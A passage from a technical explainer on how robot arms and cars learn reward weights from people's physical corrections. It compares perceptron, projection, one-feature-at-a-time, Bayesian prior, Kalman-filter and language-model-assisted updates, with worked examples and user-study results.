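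Regret can be low even when the weights are wrong, as in the example of the phone lying against the laptop. Suppose the robot starts with no weight on either object and receives the three pushes described earlier, with feature differences of (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1). The perceptron adds these to get weights of (1, 1). If the person cares only about the laptop, the true weights are (1, 0), but the robot has no regret as long as the two objects stay together. Once someone moves the phone, a path that is 0.2 farther from the laptop and 0.3 closer to the phone may become available. The robot would reject this path even though the person would prefer it.

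The bound permits this because it limits the total regret over all rounds, but not when the regret occurs. In this case, a single correction would change the weights to (1.2, 0.7) and the robot would then accept the path, but someone has to be present to make the correction.

The example also shows that, with these updates, the starting weights settle ambiguity that data cannot remove. Projections and fixed steps move the weights only along the feature differences in the corrections. The robot gave the phone as much weight as the laptop because it started with equal weights and every push raised both equally. If it had started at (0.5, 0), the gap of 0.5 would have remained after any number of pushes past the two objects together.

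*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends this kind of guarantee to many sorts of feedback, including steering corrections and remarks such as "avoid doors". The method converts each piece of feedback into a loss, which measures how badly the current weights fit it, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. The perceptron rule is one such update. This bound, too, limits the teacher's hidden loss, not the error in the weights.

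### How the rules perform

In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) found that passive-aggressive updates, which use projection to change the weights only as much as a correction requires, gave no significant gain over updates of arbitrary size and often did worst. They used four kinds of problem: finding paths through a seven-dimensional grid, planning a tour of 20 points, planning tours for four travellers among 40 points, and ranking web pages. Simulated experts improved each proposed solution step by step, and the researchers counted the steps as the expert's effort. In some tests the expert also used features hidden from the learner, so no weights could fit every correction.

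A perceptron whose step grew with the expert's effort did best in most tests, especially those with a hidden feature. It did worst in the four-traveller problem without hidden features, possibly because the large early corrections moved its weights too far. The plain perceptron did best at ranking web pages, where the experts' choices came from real relevance labels that no linear reward fits perfectly.

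Goetschalckx and colleagues attribute the poor results of passive-aggressive updates to noise, since a method that changes the weights enough to fit each new correction also fits the mistaken ones. In the grid, though, these updates did worst even without a hidden feature. There the solver planned two moves ahead while the expert could reorder three, so some corrections resulted from the solver's shorter lookahead and would have occurred even with perfect weights. A robot arm with a mediocre path planner has the same problem. People will correct plans that are bad for reasons unrelated to the weights, and a projection will still change the weights until they fit the correction.

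Crammer and colleagues had anticipated this danger and proposed two versions that limit the step size. One caps τ at a chosen constant, and the other adds a constant to the denominator of τ so that every step is shorter. With a cap of 0.2, the cup robot's weights would move to (0.94, 0.32, 0.48), the same as with a fixed step of α = 0.2. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggested limiting the updates as future work but did not test it. Their weights also started at zero with a margin of 1, so we can't conclude much from their comparison about a robot that starts from reasonable weights and moves them only as far as the boundary.

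The main evidence with people is the user study of pushes described at the start, which Losey and colleagues also report. Ten people from the Berkeley community took part, all with technical backgrounds, and each tried every task twice with an arm that learned by the fixed step and twice with one that only yielded and sprang back. Besides reducing force and contact time, learning brought the arm's motion closer to the desired path. On seven-point scales, where higher is better, participants gave these ratings:

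| Rating | Arm that springs back | Arm that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

All the differences except the one in predictability were statistically significant.

In every task, though, the arm had only one unknown weight. The weight on speed was fixed, and the arm had to learn how much one other feature counted. With a single unknown, there is only one direction to move, so every distance measure gives the same answer. In the cup example, if the speed and uprightness weights were fixed at 1 and 0.5, the clearance weight would come out at 0.583 whether we minimized the straight-line distance, the sum of the changes or the largest change. The study is good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but it did not test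 how to choose among several explanations of a push. Losey and colleagues ran a second study with more than one unknown weight, to test whether the robot should update only one at a time.

### Why trust the current weights?

Ahuja and Orlin describe an application in which a small change is valuable in itself. Drivers choose the routes that are cheapest for them, which may not be the most efficient for the whole network. A planner can add tolls until drivers choose the efficient routes, and may want to keep the total toll or the highest toll as low as possible. The current costs are known, and every change to them costs someone money.

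The earthquake example is closer to the robot's situation. Geologists want to know how fast seismic waves cross each part of a region, but their stations record only when the waves arrive. They look for travel times that fit the arrivals and stay close to estimates based on the local geology. Keeping the change small is a good choice here only because the estimates contain information that the arrivals do not.

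A robot's current weights may contain such information if they come from many earlier corrections or from a careful designer, but they may also be a guess. In the ten-person study, the researchers deliberately started the arm with the wrong weights. The starting weights can also have a permanent effect. Suppose a second cup robot starts with weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), which already fit the push away from the laptop and the two later corrections. Its weights don't change, while the first robot's end at (0.85, 0.5, 0.45). The first robot would then accept a path that is 0.2 faster and 0.2 less upright, and the second would refuse it, even though both received the same corrections and have weights that fit all of them.

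Losey and colleagues' derivation shows that staying close to the initial weights means assuming they are probably about right, with α as the variance of that belief. Using one α for every feature also assumes equal confidence in every weight. A distance scaled by the confidence in each weight would avoid that second assumption.

Keeping weight changes small does not necessarily keep a robot from surprising people, because a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. As the clearance weight rises, the best path may stay on one side of the laptop and then suddenly switch to the other. Participants in the ten-person study found the learning arm no more predictable than the one that sprang back, and one said that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". To limit surprise, a robot would have to measure the change in its plans instead of the change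 in its weights.

### Dependence on units

The nearest weights also depend on the scale the designer chooses for each feature. Suppose the clearance score runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The same preferences then require a clearance weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, and ΔΦ for the push becomes (−0.3, 6, −0.1). The projection gives a different answer even though the physical situation is the same. The table converts each answer back to the original units.

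| Clearance score | Weights after the projection |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | (0.998, 0.582, 0.499) |
| 0 to 1 | (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) |
| 0 to 0.1 | (0.33, 0.21, 0.28) |

On the larger scale, a tiny change in the clearance weight has a big effect, so the projection barely changes the other weights, much like the update that minimises the sum of the changes. On the smaller scale, the clearance weight would have to change much more to have the same effect, so the projection cuts the other two weights instead. The unit therefore determines whether the correction is interpreted as "clearance matters more" or "speed matters less". This affects behaviour, because a path that is 0.3 faster and 0.5 less upright is acceptable under the weights in the first two rows but not under those in the last.

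Losey and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, so it doesn't matter if one is measured in millimetres and another in metres. The designer must still decide what clearance counts as 1. If it is 10 cm in one design and a metre in another, the two robots will learn different things from the same push. Ahuja and Orlin's measures let the designer set a penalty for changing each cost, which makes the decision explicit but no easier.

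A robot can avoid depending on units by measuring each change as a proportion of the current weight, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as going from 1 to 2. Minimising the sum of the squared proportions gives about (0.35, 0.25, 0.45) on any of the three scales. This robot attributes most of the disagreement to the speed weight because that weight started out largest. It relies on the current weights even more than the other robots do, and like the multiplicative update, it can never change a weight that starts at zero.

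## Updating one feature at a time

People rarely change only one thing when they correct a robot's motion. Someone who pushes a robot arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, because the arm has many joints and one hand cannot control them all. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes someone dragging an arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The paper's remedy is to let people edit the scene instead.

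The fixed-step update treats all these changes as deliberate. Suppose a robot's features are speed, closeness to the table and uprightness, its weights are (1, 0, 0.5), and a downward push gives ΔΦ = (0, +0.5, −0.3). With α = 1, the weights become (1, 0.5, 0.2). The robot will now carry the cup lower, but it will also tip the cup more readily in places where nobody touched the arm. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person then has to make another push, with ΔΦ = (0, 0, +0.3), to restore the uprightness weight to its correct value of 0.5.

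In a 2018 paper, Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues proposed changing only one weight per correction. The paper's abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Losey and colleagues later described the full derivation and tests.

### Guessing which feature the person meant

The rule assumes that at any moment the person intends to change a single feature. The robot then has to work out which one:

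1. The robot's plan ξ_R is the best one under its current weights. If weight i rose slightly and the robot replanned, the plan's feature totals would move in some direction, J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_R)/∂θᵢ. This list has an entry for every feature, because a plan that gains clearance, for example, usually loses speed.
2. A perfect corrector who wanted to change only weight i would move the totals exactly along J_i. Real people only come close, so the likelihood of the observed change is P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|). The absolute value covers people who want the weight lowered.
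3. The robot picks the i with the highest likelihood, which is the one with the largest |J_i·ΔΦ|.
4. Calculating J_i during a push is too slow. Losey and colleagues replace it with a list that has 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so |J_i·ΔΦ| becomes |ΔΦᵢ|. The robot therefore picks the feature that changed most and adds αΔΦᵢ to its weight alone.

After the downward push, this rule gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), with the weight on uprightness unchanged. Minimising the sum of the changes would adjust the same weight as this rule does, but just far enough for the two plans to tie.

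The fourth step can change the answer. For example, the robot that passes the laptop has weights of (1, 0.2, 0.5) for speed, clearance and uprightness. Suppose its best plan responds to each weight as shown in this table. The last two columns give |J_i·ΔΦ| for the original push and for a longer detour.

| Weight that rises | J_i | Original push, (−0.3, +0.6, −0.1) | Longer detour, (−0.5, +0.4, 0) |
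|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | (0.29, −0.2, −0.5) | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Clearance | (−0.2, 1, 0) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Uprightness | (−0.5, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

For the original push, both versions of the rule pick clearance. With equal priors, the likelihoods give clearance a probability of only about 47%, but the robot updates as if clearance were certain. For the longer detour, the full version picks clearance, while the shortcut picks speed, because speed changed by 0.5 and clearance by 0.4. With α = 0.5, the shortcut lowers the speed weight from 1 to 0.75. The robot will then move more slowly everywhere, although the person accepted a slower path only to avoid the laptop. Losey and colleagues fixed the weight on path length in their simulations, so this mistake could not occur there.

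The shortcut assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. This is never exactly true for a feature that already has some weight. A very small change to the best plan leaves the total reward essentially unchanged, so any gain in one weighted feature must come with a loss in another. In the table, raising the clearance weight increases clearance by 1 unit, worth 0.2, and reduces speed by 0.2, also worth 0.2.

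Like a projection, the rule depends on the features' scales, so Losey and colleagues normalise them to have the same sensitivity. If clearance ran from 0 to 0.1, the rule would pick speed for the original push. The assumption of one intended change applies to each timestep separately, so someone can still lower the cup at one moment and level it at the next. But if they deliberately do both at once, the robot ignores one of the changes.

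### A side effect larger than the intended change

Suppose the person cares a lot about the laptop, with true weights of (1, 3, 0.5), and the robot starts at (1, 0.2, 0.5). The person nudges the arm away from the laptop, but its wrist twists under their hand, so ΔΦ = (0, +0.2, −0.4). The nudge is still an improvement by their standards, since it gains 0.6 from clearance and loses 0.2 from the tilt. The one-at-a-time rule picks uprightness because it changed most. The arm still passes too close to the laptop, so the person nudges it twice more in the same way. They then notice the tilt and level the cup three times, each time with ΔΦ = (0, 0, +0.4). With α = 0.5, the weights change as follows:

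| | All weights at once | One weight at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.2, 0.5) | (1, 0.2, 0.5) |
| After three nudges | (1, 0.5, −0.1) | (1, 0.2, −0.1) |
| After levelling the cup three times | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.2, 0.5) |

Both robots prefer a tilted cup for a time. But by the end the first has learned something about the laptop, while the second is back where it started after six corrections. The full version of the rule would not have prevented this. With the J_i from the earlier table, the first nudge scores 0.4 for uprightness and 0.2 for clearance.

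If the wrist twisted in a random direction each time, the errors in the uprightness weight would tend to cancel out. The clearance weight would still never move, as long as the twist was always the larger change.

### Simulated corrections

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation of a point robot carrying coffee across a plane. The robot had to learn one weight for the cup's height above the table and another for its distance from the person. Both weights started at 0, and the true values were 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person. With an ideal corrector, the two rules behaved identically and reached the true weights.

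The researchers then added noise to the corrections and biased them so that the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body. Over 100 runs, the person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated all its weights at once, and 3.56, about a third fewer, when it updated one at a time. When the robot updated all its weights, it learned early on that distance from the person mattered, and the person used later corrections to undo this. However, the simulated person fit the one-at-a-time rule's assumption that people want to change one feature and change the other by accident.

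### Twelve people and a Kinova arm

Twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected a seven-jointed Kinova JACO2 arm as it put a cup down on a table. The arm's features were path length, distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both rules. The researchers showed participants the initial and desired paths and explained how the current rule worked, but did not ask them to correct one thing at a time.

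The table shows how updating one weight at a time compared with updating them all.

| Measure | Only table distance wrong | Table distance and cup angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Table distance in the final learned plan | Worse | Better |
| Cup angle in the final learned plan | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
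| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less | No significant difference |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The final learned plan also had lower regret when both features were wrong, but not when only the table distance was wrong. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful for complex teaching tasks, and they expect most real tasks to need corrections to several features.

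The rule may do worse on table distance because it updates the table weight less often. The all-at-once robot adjusts that weight whenever a push changes the cup's height, while the one-at-a-time robot adjusts it only when the height changes more than the angle does. The one-at-a-time robot can therefore miss useful evidence about the only weight that needs to change, but it is also less likely to move the cup weight away from its correct starting value.

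The drop in wrong updates does not by itself show that the rule picks the right feature. A rule that updated one weight chosen at random would also make fewer wrong updates, because it would make fewer updates overall. The share of updates that went the wrong way would be a better measure.

Participants rated the robot that updated one feature at a time as better at learning what they wanted to change, and said they had less need to undo its mistakes. They did not feel significantly more successful with it, or find mistakes significantly easier to undo. Knowing which rule was running may have affected their answers. They pushed about as long and as hard with either rule, and the regret of the path the arm followed did not differ overall, so the benefit was mostly in the final weights.

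### A later comparison

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) object that updating one weight at a time slows the robot's learning. Their method updates all the weights at once but adds a correction from a neural network, which they train beforehand on simulated people with assumed preferences and errors. Twelve participants used it to teach a Franka arm three tasks, each with three or four features. Compared with the one-at-a-time rule, regret was lower and participants spent less time correcting the arm. With the one-at-a-time rule and another older method, some participants corrected the arm for a long time while regret stayed high, and others gave up after a few corrections.

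The designers had trained StROL on likely preferences that included two of the three tasks, so it started with information that the one-at-a-time robot lacked. The study did not test the plain all-at-once rule, so the results do not show whether updating one weight is better or worse than updating them all.

### Do people correct one thing at a time?

None of these experiments recorded what people intended by each push, and better final weights are only indirect evidence of it. With the same α, the one-at-a-time rule also takes smaller steps than the all-at-once rule, which limits the damage from accidental changes. A fairer comparison would include an all-at-once robot with a lower α.

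*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides some evidence from full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real arm carrying a mug, with four goals in mind: hold the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid people. They were asked to focus on whatever the robot did not understand. When the robot named a feature it was uncertain about, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising that feature, but the other features varied more than when the robot named nothing. People can evidently aim at one feature when asked, but the extra variation in the others is a good reason to distrust changes in them. It does little to justify assuming that the largest change is the intended one.

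In another condition, the robot showed its current behaviour without naming a feature, which is closer to what someone sees before making a correction. Participants often misidentified the feature the robot had not learned. A person can therefore intend to correct only one feature and still choose the wrong one.

To test the rule directly, researchers could ask people after each push what they had wanted to change, without telling them how the robot learns. The rule works only if, in most cases, people name one feature and that feature is the one that changed most. In the twisting-wrist example, they would name only clearance, but uprightness would have changed more.

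People may not report their intentions accurately, so a second test should rely on their movements. Researchers could vary the arm's starting posture so that lowering it tends to tip the cup forwards in some trials and backwards in others. A tilt that reverses with the posture is probably a side effect, while one that stays the same is probably intended. Researchers could also compare corrections by effort. Wang, Wang and Goncharova (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that corrections involving more physical effort tend to be more precise, so accidental changes should shrink when people work harder.

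*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people, each recorded with the robot's planned path, the moment of intervention and the corrected path. Wang treats each correction as a preference for one behaviour over another and does not test how many features the person meant to change. The data is enough to start studying part of that question.

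Any such analysis should also consider what people do next. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues that successive corrections are connected and that learning from each one separately loses information. If someone tilts a cup while lowering it and then immediately levels it, the second push is evidence that the tilt was an accident. The absence of a second push is weaker evidence that the tilt was deliberate, since people tend to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot, as Wang and colleagues found.

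## Priors over the weights

The rule of updating only the feature that changed most assumes that people correct one thing at a time. A prior makes such assumptions explicit and ranks the weights that satisfy the inequality. All four explanations of the push away from the laptop satisfy it, so a robot that assumes error-free corrections can rank them only by their prior probabilities. A robot that allows for mistakes has a fifth candidate, its current weights, because the person may have pushed by accident.

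The priors in this table are invented. The last column uses the probabilistic choice formula with β = 5 and two options, the robot's plan and the pushed plan.

| Explanation | Prior | Posterior if people never err | Posterior with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights are right | 0.40 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Clearance matters more | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Clearance matters far more | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
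| Speed matters less | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| The person wants the cup tilted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people never err, the push rules out the current weights and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. With β = 5, the size of the gain also matters. Someone with a clearance weight of 3 gains 1.45 from the push and would almost certainly make it, while someone with a weight of 0.6 gains only 0.01 and would choose the pushed plan about 51% of the time. The push is therefore stronger evidence for "far more" than for "more", but the prior counts against "far more".

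The zero in the last row comes from a prior against negative uprightness weights. It rules out the tilted-cup explanation permanently, because zero times any likelihood is zero. A prior of 0.001 would have almost the same effect on a coffee robot, but later corrections could still make the explanation probable. If the robot's real job were to empty cups into a sink, six pushes that each lowered uprightness by 0.4 would raise the explanation's probability from 0.001 to about 0.70.

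### Minimal change as a special case

Take a Gaussian prior centred on the current weights, with a variance σᵢ² for each weight. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

−½ Σ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²/σᵢ².

If people never err, the most probable weights after a correction are those that maximize this sum subject to θ′·ΔΦ ≥ 0. They lie at the nearest point on the boundary, with each weight's change measured in standard deviations. Each weight changes in proportion to σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ. This is the ordinary projection when the variances are equal, but unequal variances lead to different inferred weights from the same push.

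| Prior variances (speed, clearance, uprightness) | Nearest weights that fit the push |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.5, 0.45) |
| (0.01, 1, 1) | (0.998, 0.572, 0.438) |
| (1, 0.01, 1) | (0.334, 0.213, 0.278) |

The robot raises the clearance weight if the designer is sure of the speed weight, and lowers the speed weight if the designer is sure of the clearance weight. The last row also matches the earlier result for a clearance score that ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. Shrinking a feature's scale tenfold has the same effect as dividing its weight's prior variance by 100, so the choice of units implicitly sets how confident the prior is about that weight.

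The fixed step assumed the same variance α for every weight, but it can be adapted in the same way. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the update as θ′ = θ + ΣΔΦ, where Σ is the prior's covariance matrix. Here Σ is diagonal, with one variance for each weight. With variances of (0.01, 1, 1), the push moves the weights to (0.997, 0.8, 0.4).

Minimal change uses only the peak of the posterior, which can be far from its average. With variances of 1, the peak is at (0.85, 0.5, 0.45), where the two plans tie. The average of all the settings that fit the push, weighted by the same prior, is about (0.55, 1.11, 0.35), which makes the clearance weight about twice the speed weight. A robot that uses the average will take much wider detours than one that moves to the boundary, although both have the same posterior.

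### Why more corrections do not wash the prior out

More data cannot correct a rough prior in a direction the data don't inform, so the common defense that data will eventually overwhelm the prior fails there. Two weights are enough to show this. Let θ₁ be the weight on the laptop and θ₂ the weight on the phone lying against it, and let s = θ₁ + θ₂ and d = θ₁ − θ₂. Every push past the pair changes both features equally, so the likelihood of all the pushes so far is a function L(s) that does not depend on d.

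1. Any prior factors as p(s, d) = p(s)·p(d | s).
2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to L(s)·p(s)·p(d | s).
3. Hold s fixed. Then L(s)·p(s) is a constant, and it cancels when the probabilities of d are rescaled to add up to one. So p(d | s, pushes) = p(d | s).

More pushes change only L, so the third step holds for any number of pushes. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states for statistical models in general that, given the part that the data determine, the rest has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior, for any dataset.

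Suppose two robots receive the same unlimited pushes, which establish that s = 1, and both began with independent Gaussian priors centred on zero. The first robot's prior variances were both 1, so it now estimates each weight at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The second robot's prior variance was 1 for the laptop's weight but 0.01 for the phone's, so it estimates the laptop's weight at 0.99 and the phone's at 0.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second robot appears almost certain that the person cares only about the laptop, even though it received the same pushes as the first. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), many analysts overlook this and report interval estimates for quantities that their data cannot identify.

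The robot can still learn something about d indirectly from corrections if the prior links d to s. If neither weight can be negative, learning that s = 1 confines d to the range from −1 to 1. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some models a prior can even identify a parameter that the likelihood leaves unidentified. If the robot's designer were certain that people care half as much about phones as about laptops, the pushes would fix the weights at 0.67 for laptops and 0.33 for phones, but the ratio between them would come from the designer's assumption.

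A designer cannot avoid this problem by making the prior on d flat over all real numbers. According to *The Bayesian Way*, the posterior in such a model is usable only if the prior on the parameters the data do not inform, given the rest, is a proper distribution. A flat prior over the whole real line is not proper because its total is infinite, and more pushes cannot change that.

### A Kalman filter for corrections

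A robot that stores only one list of weights doesn't record how certain it is of each one. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop near a table. With the preference perceptron, which takes a fixed step along ΔΦ, the robot learns to avoid both, although it should be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

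They supply the missing record with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights. The robot's belief about them is Gaussian, with mean θ and covariance matrix P, which holds the variance of each weight and the extent to which errors in different weights go together. The filter needs two models:

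- **Transition model:** θᵗ = θᵗ⁻¹ + m, where m is Gaussian noise with covariance M. The person's weights stay roughly constant between corrections but may drift, since people do not always know exactly what they want.
- **Observation model:** Φ(ξ_H) = Φ(ξ*) + n, where ξ* is the best plan under the person's weights and n is Gaussian noise with covariance N. The person aims for the best plan and misses.

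Each correction then triggers four steps:

1. Calculate H, a matrix of how much each feature total of the best plan would change if each weight rose slightly. Its columns are the J_i of the one-at-a-time rule.
2. Calculate the gain, K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹.
3. Update the weights: θ′ = θ + KΔΦ.
4. Update the covariance: P′ = (I − KH)(P + M), where I is the identity matrix.

The third step is the perceptron's update with the matrix K in place of the learning rate α. An engineer chooses α by hand, while K is calculated from the robot's uncertainty and how informative the scene is. For a single weight with P = 1, M = 0, H = 0.5 and N = 0.25, the gain is 1 for the first correction, 0.67 for the second and 0.5 for the third, while the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The robot therefore learns quickly at first, and later corrections change its estimate less. If M is above zero,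 the gain levels off instead of shrinking towards zero, so the robot can keep adapting to a person whose preferences change.

If H is zero, so is the gain, and the variance does not fall. For the laptop and phone, H measures only the sum of the weights. If M is zero and the two weights start out independent with equal variances, the variance of their difference stays at its prior value. With unequal variances it can fall, because learning the sum then gives some evidence about the difference, but only to a limit set by the prior. For example, with prior variances of 1 and 0.01, the variance of the difference can fall from 1.01 to no lower than about 0.04. Like the perceptron, the filter cannot resolve this ambiguity, but it does track the remaining uncertainty.

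The filter's observation model assumes more about people than the inequality does, because it treats someone who nudges the arm a little as having aimed for the ideal path and fallen short. The covariance update does not use ΔΦ, so for a given H, the robot is as confident after two contradictory pushes as after two that agree.

### Simulated tests of the filter

Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot arm carrying coffee that had to learn one weight for passing over a laptop and one for crossing a table. They varied the starting, laptop and table positions across 48 scenes. The simulated person's corrections violated the filter's assumption of unbiased noise. Each correction moved only the point with the largest error towards its place on the ideal path.

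The perceptron and the Kalman filter each ran 100 times on randomly chosen scenes. The perceptron's learning rate at each step was the average of the filter's gains across its runs, so neither method took larger steps overall. A third learner used the filter to pick its own scenes and ran once, because its choices were deterministic. The true weights were +1 and −1, and all three learners began at zero. Both Kalman learners ended with less error in their weights and less regret than the perceptron. Choosing scenes helped most in a second test, where the robot started with one weight nearly right, at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and had no information about the other.

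The priors in these tests were unusually well calibrated. Every initial weight was exactly one standard deviation from its true value, with either an error of 1 and a variance of 1 or an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The tests therefore show what a filter gains from a well-calibrated prior. They did not include a robot that started out confident and wrong, which would correct its error very slowly. They also had no human participants.

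### Using the covariance

Because P′ does not depend on what the person does, the robot can calculate it for each possible scene in advance and choose the scene that makes P′ smallest. It might change its own starting position, or show the person a virtual desk. The best scenes are those where a small change in the weights would change the best path a lot. The robot learns nothing from a laptop far from the path, since no small correction would affect the laptop's distance score. In one simulation, the robot started between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about both, and nearer the table when it was less sure about the table.

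Once the person has left, the robot can use P to plan cautiously. For k weights, Losey and O'Malley take 2k + 1 settings: the estimate, plus the settings one standard deviation to either side of it along each column of the square root of P. The robot scores each path by its lowest reward across these settings and picks the path with the highest score. When uncertainty is low, this gives nearly the same path as ordinary planning. When the robot was unsure about the table, it kept its distance.

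That search is slow for an arm with many joints, so they reverse its order. The robot finds the best reward available under each setting, picks the setting where that reward is lowest, and plans for that setting alone. The resulting plan may not be cautious, as in this invented example with one uncertain weight.

| Path | Weight one standard deviation low | Estimated weight | Weight one standard deviation high |
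|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The full search picks path C, whose reward is never less than 0.3. The shortcut compares the best entries in the columns, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, chooses the low weight and takes path B. If the weight is high, the robot loses 1.0 on path B.

### Where a prior can come from

Designers supply most priors. In Jin and colleagues' directional method, for example, the prior is the starting box, with equal probability inside and none outside. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) lists three sources for a complete starting reward: a weighted sum that a person writes, a reward function that a language model generates, and one that a robot infers from demonstrations.

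Another common assumption is sparsity, meaning either that most features do not matter or that a correction concerns only a few of them. A Laplace prior on the change in each weight, with a sharp peak at zero, expresses the second version. Among updates that explain the correction equally well, the most probable under this prior is the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes.

Data from earlier users can replace guesswork in choosing the prior, provided that the new user resembles them. A single Gaussian may summarise their weights badly. If half of them gave clearance a weight of 0.2 and the other half 1.8, the Gaussian would peak at 1.0, which suits none of them. A prior with two peaks fits better, but a robot that tracks only one list of weights needs a way to use it.

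StROL, the method that Mehta and colleagues tested against the one-at-a-time rule, provides one. Let e = θ* − θ be the robot's current error, and let g̃ be the direction of its update, so that θ′ = θ + αg̃. Expanding the squares shows that the update brings the weights closer to the truth exactly when

α‖g̃‖² < 2e·g̃.

The step must point broadly towards the true weights and not overshoot them too far. If the true weights in the cup example are (1, 0.6, 0.5), the plain fixed step meets this condition when α is below about 1.04. The distance to the true weights falls from 0.40 to 0.37 with α = 1, but rises to 0.50 with α = 1.2.

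A robot cannot check the condition during deployment because it does not know θ*. Before deployment, it can draw many possible values of θ* from the prior and simulate the noisy corrections that a person with those weights might make. StROL trains a neural network on these cases to produce an extra term ĝ, which it adds to the original update g to get g̃ = g + ĝ. Training favors terms that meet the condition by as wide a margin as possible. In an example where people want the arm either to avoid a laptop or to ignore it, the original rule responds gradually and inconsistently to nearby pushes. The trained rule maps one range of pushes to "avoid" and the opposite range to "ignore".

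Mehta and colleagues simulated 250 drivers near a robot car and 100 people correcting a robot arm. When the simulated people resembled those in training, StROL beat all the alternatives. When their preferences came from a different prior, it did about as well as the older rules, with no significant differences in the arm task. A wrong prior did little harm in these tests, probably because the researchers kept ĝ no larger than g. They warn that an unlimited ĝ could keep the robot's estimate near the expected preferences, so that no one could teach it others. Even within the limit, ĝ can cancel g, so someone with unusual preferences might push the robot and see no effect.

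### Asking a language model which features matter

A remark such as "Stay away from my laptop!" contains information that a push lacks. Abi Nader and colleagues use the remark to set the prior for the push that comes with it. A language model marks each feature as relevant (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and each weight gets a prior variance of α(r + ε), where ε is very small, so the weights on irrelevant features can hardly move. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the push changes the cup robot's weights from (1, 0.2, 0.5) to about (0.999, 0.503, 0.5). This mask of r values also handles the case of the twisting wrist, because it depends on what the person said, not on which feature changed most.

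A second language model outputs a suggested change to each weight, with a confidence score. The final update averages this suggestion with the evidence from the push. If the suggested increase in the clearance weight is 0.4, full confidence gives 0.6 and no confidence gives 0.503.

The researchers compared versions of the method in simulation, scoring each by the normalised error in its weights. In the driving column, the road has a traffic cone and a puddle.

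| What the robot learned from | Robot arm | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| The push alone | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| The push, with relevant features setting the prior | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| The same, plus the suggested change | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Knowing which features mattered halved the error in driving and made almost no difference on the arm. Much of the improvement came from the suggested change. The 0.076 is an average over six phrasings with a standard error of 0.109, so results depended heavily on the wording. In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had significantly lower error than the push alone or language alone. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the combined update limited the effect of the contradiction. The method assumes unbiased suggestions and meaningful confidence scores, and the researchers did not test what happens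 without them. The second model also receives the push's feature difference before it makes its suggestion, so the method may count the same push twice.

The strength of such a prior matters as much as its source. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to mark which of 19 numbers describing a scene were relevant to an instruction. The robot then learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. A hard mask set the numbers marked irrelevant to zero, while a soft mask only penalised the reward function for responding to them. The soft mask outperformed a method without masks by up to 15%, and the unmasked method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. Hard masks from the language model did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated. A hard mask works like a prior of zero, so further demonstrations cannot restore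 a number that the language model wrongly removed.

Such mistakes were fairly common with vague instructions.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
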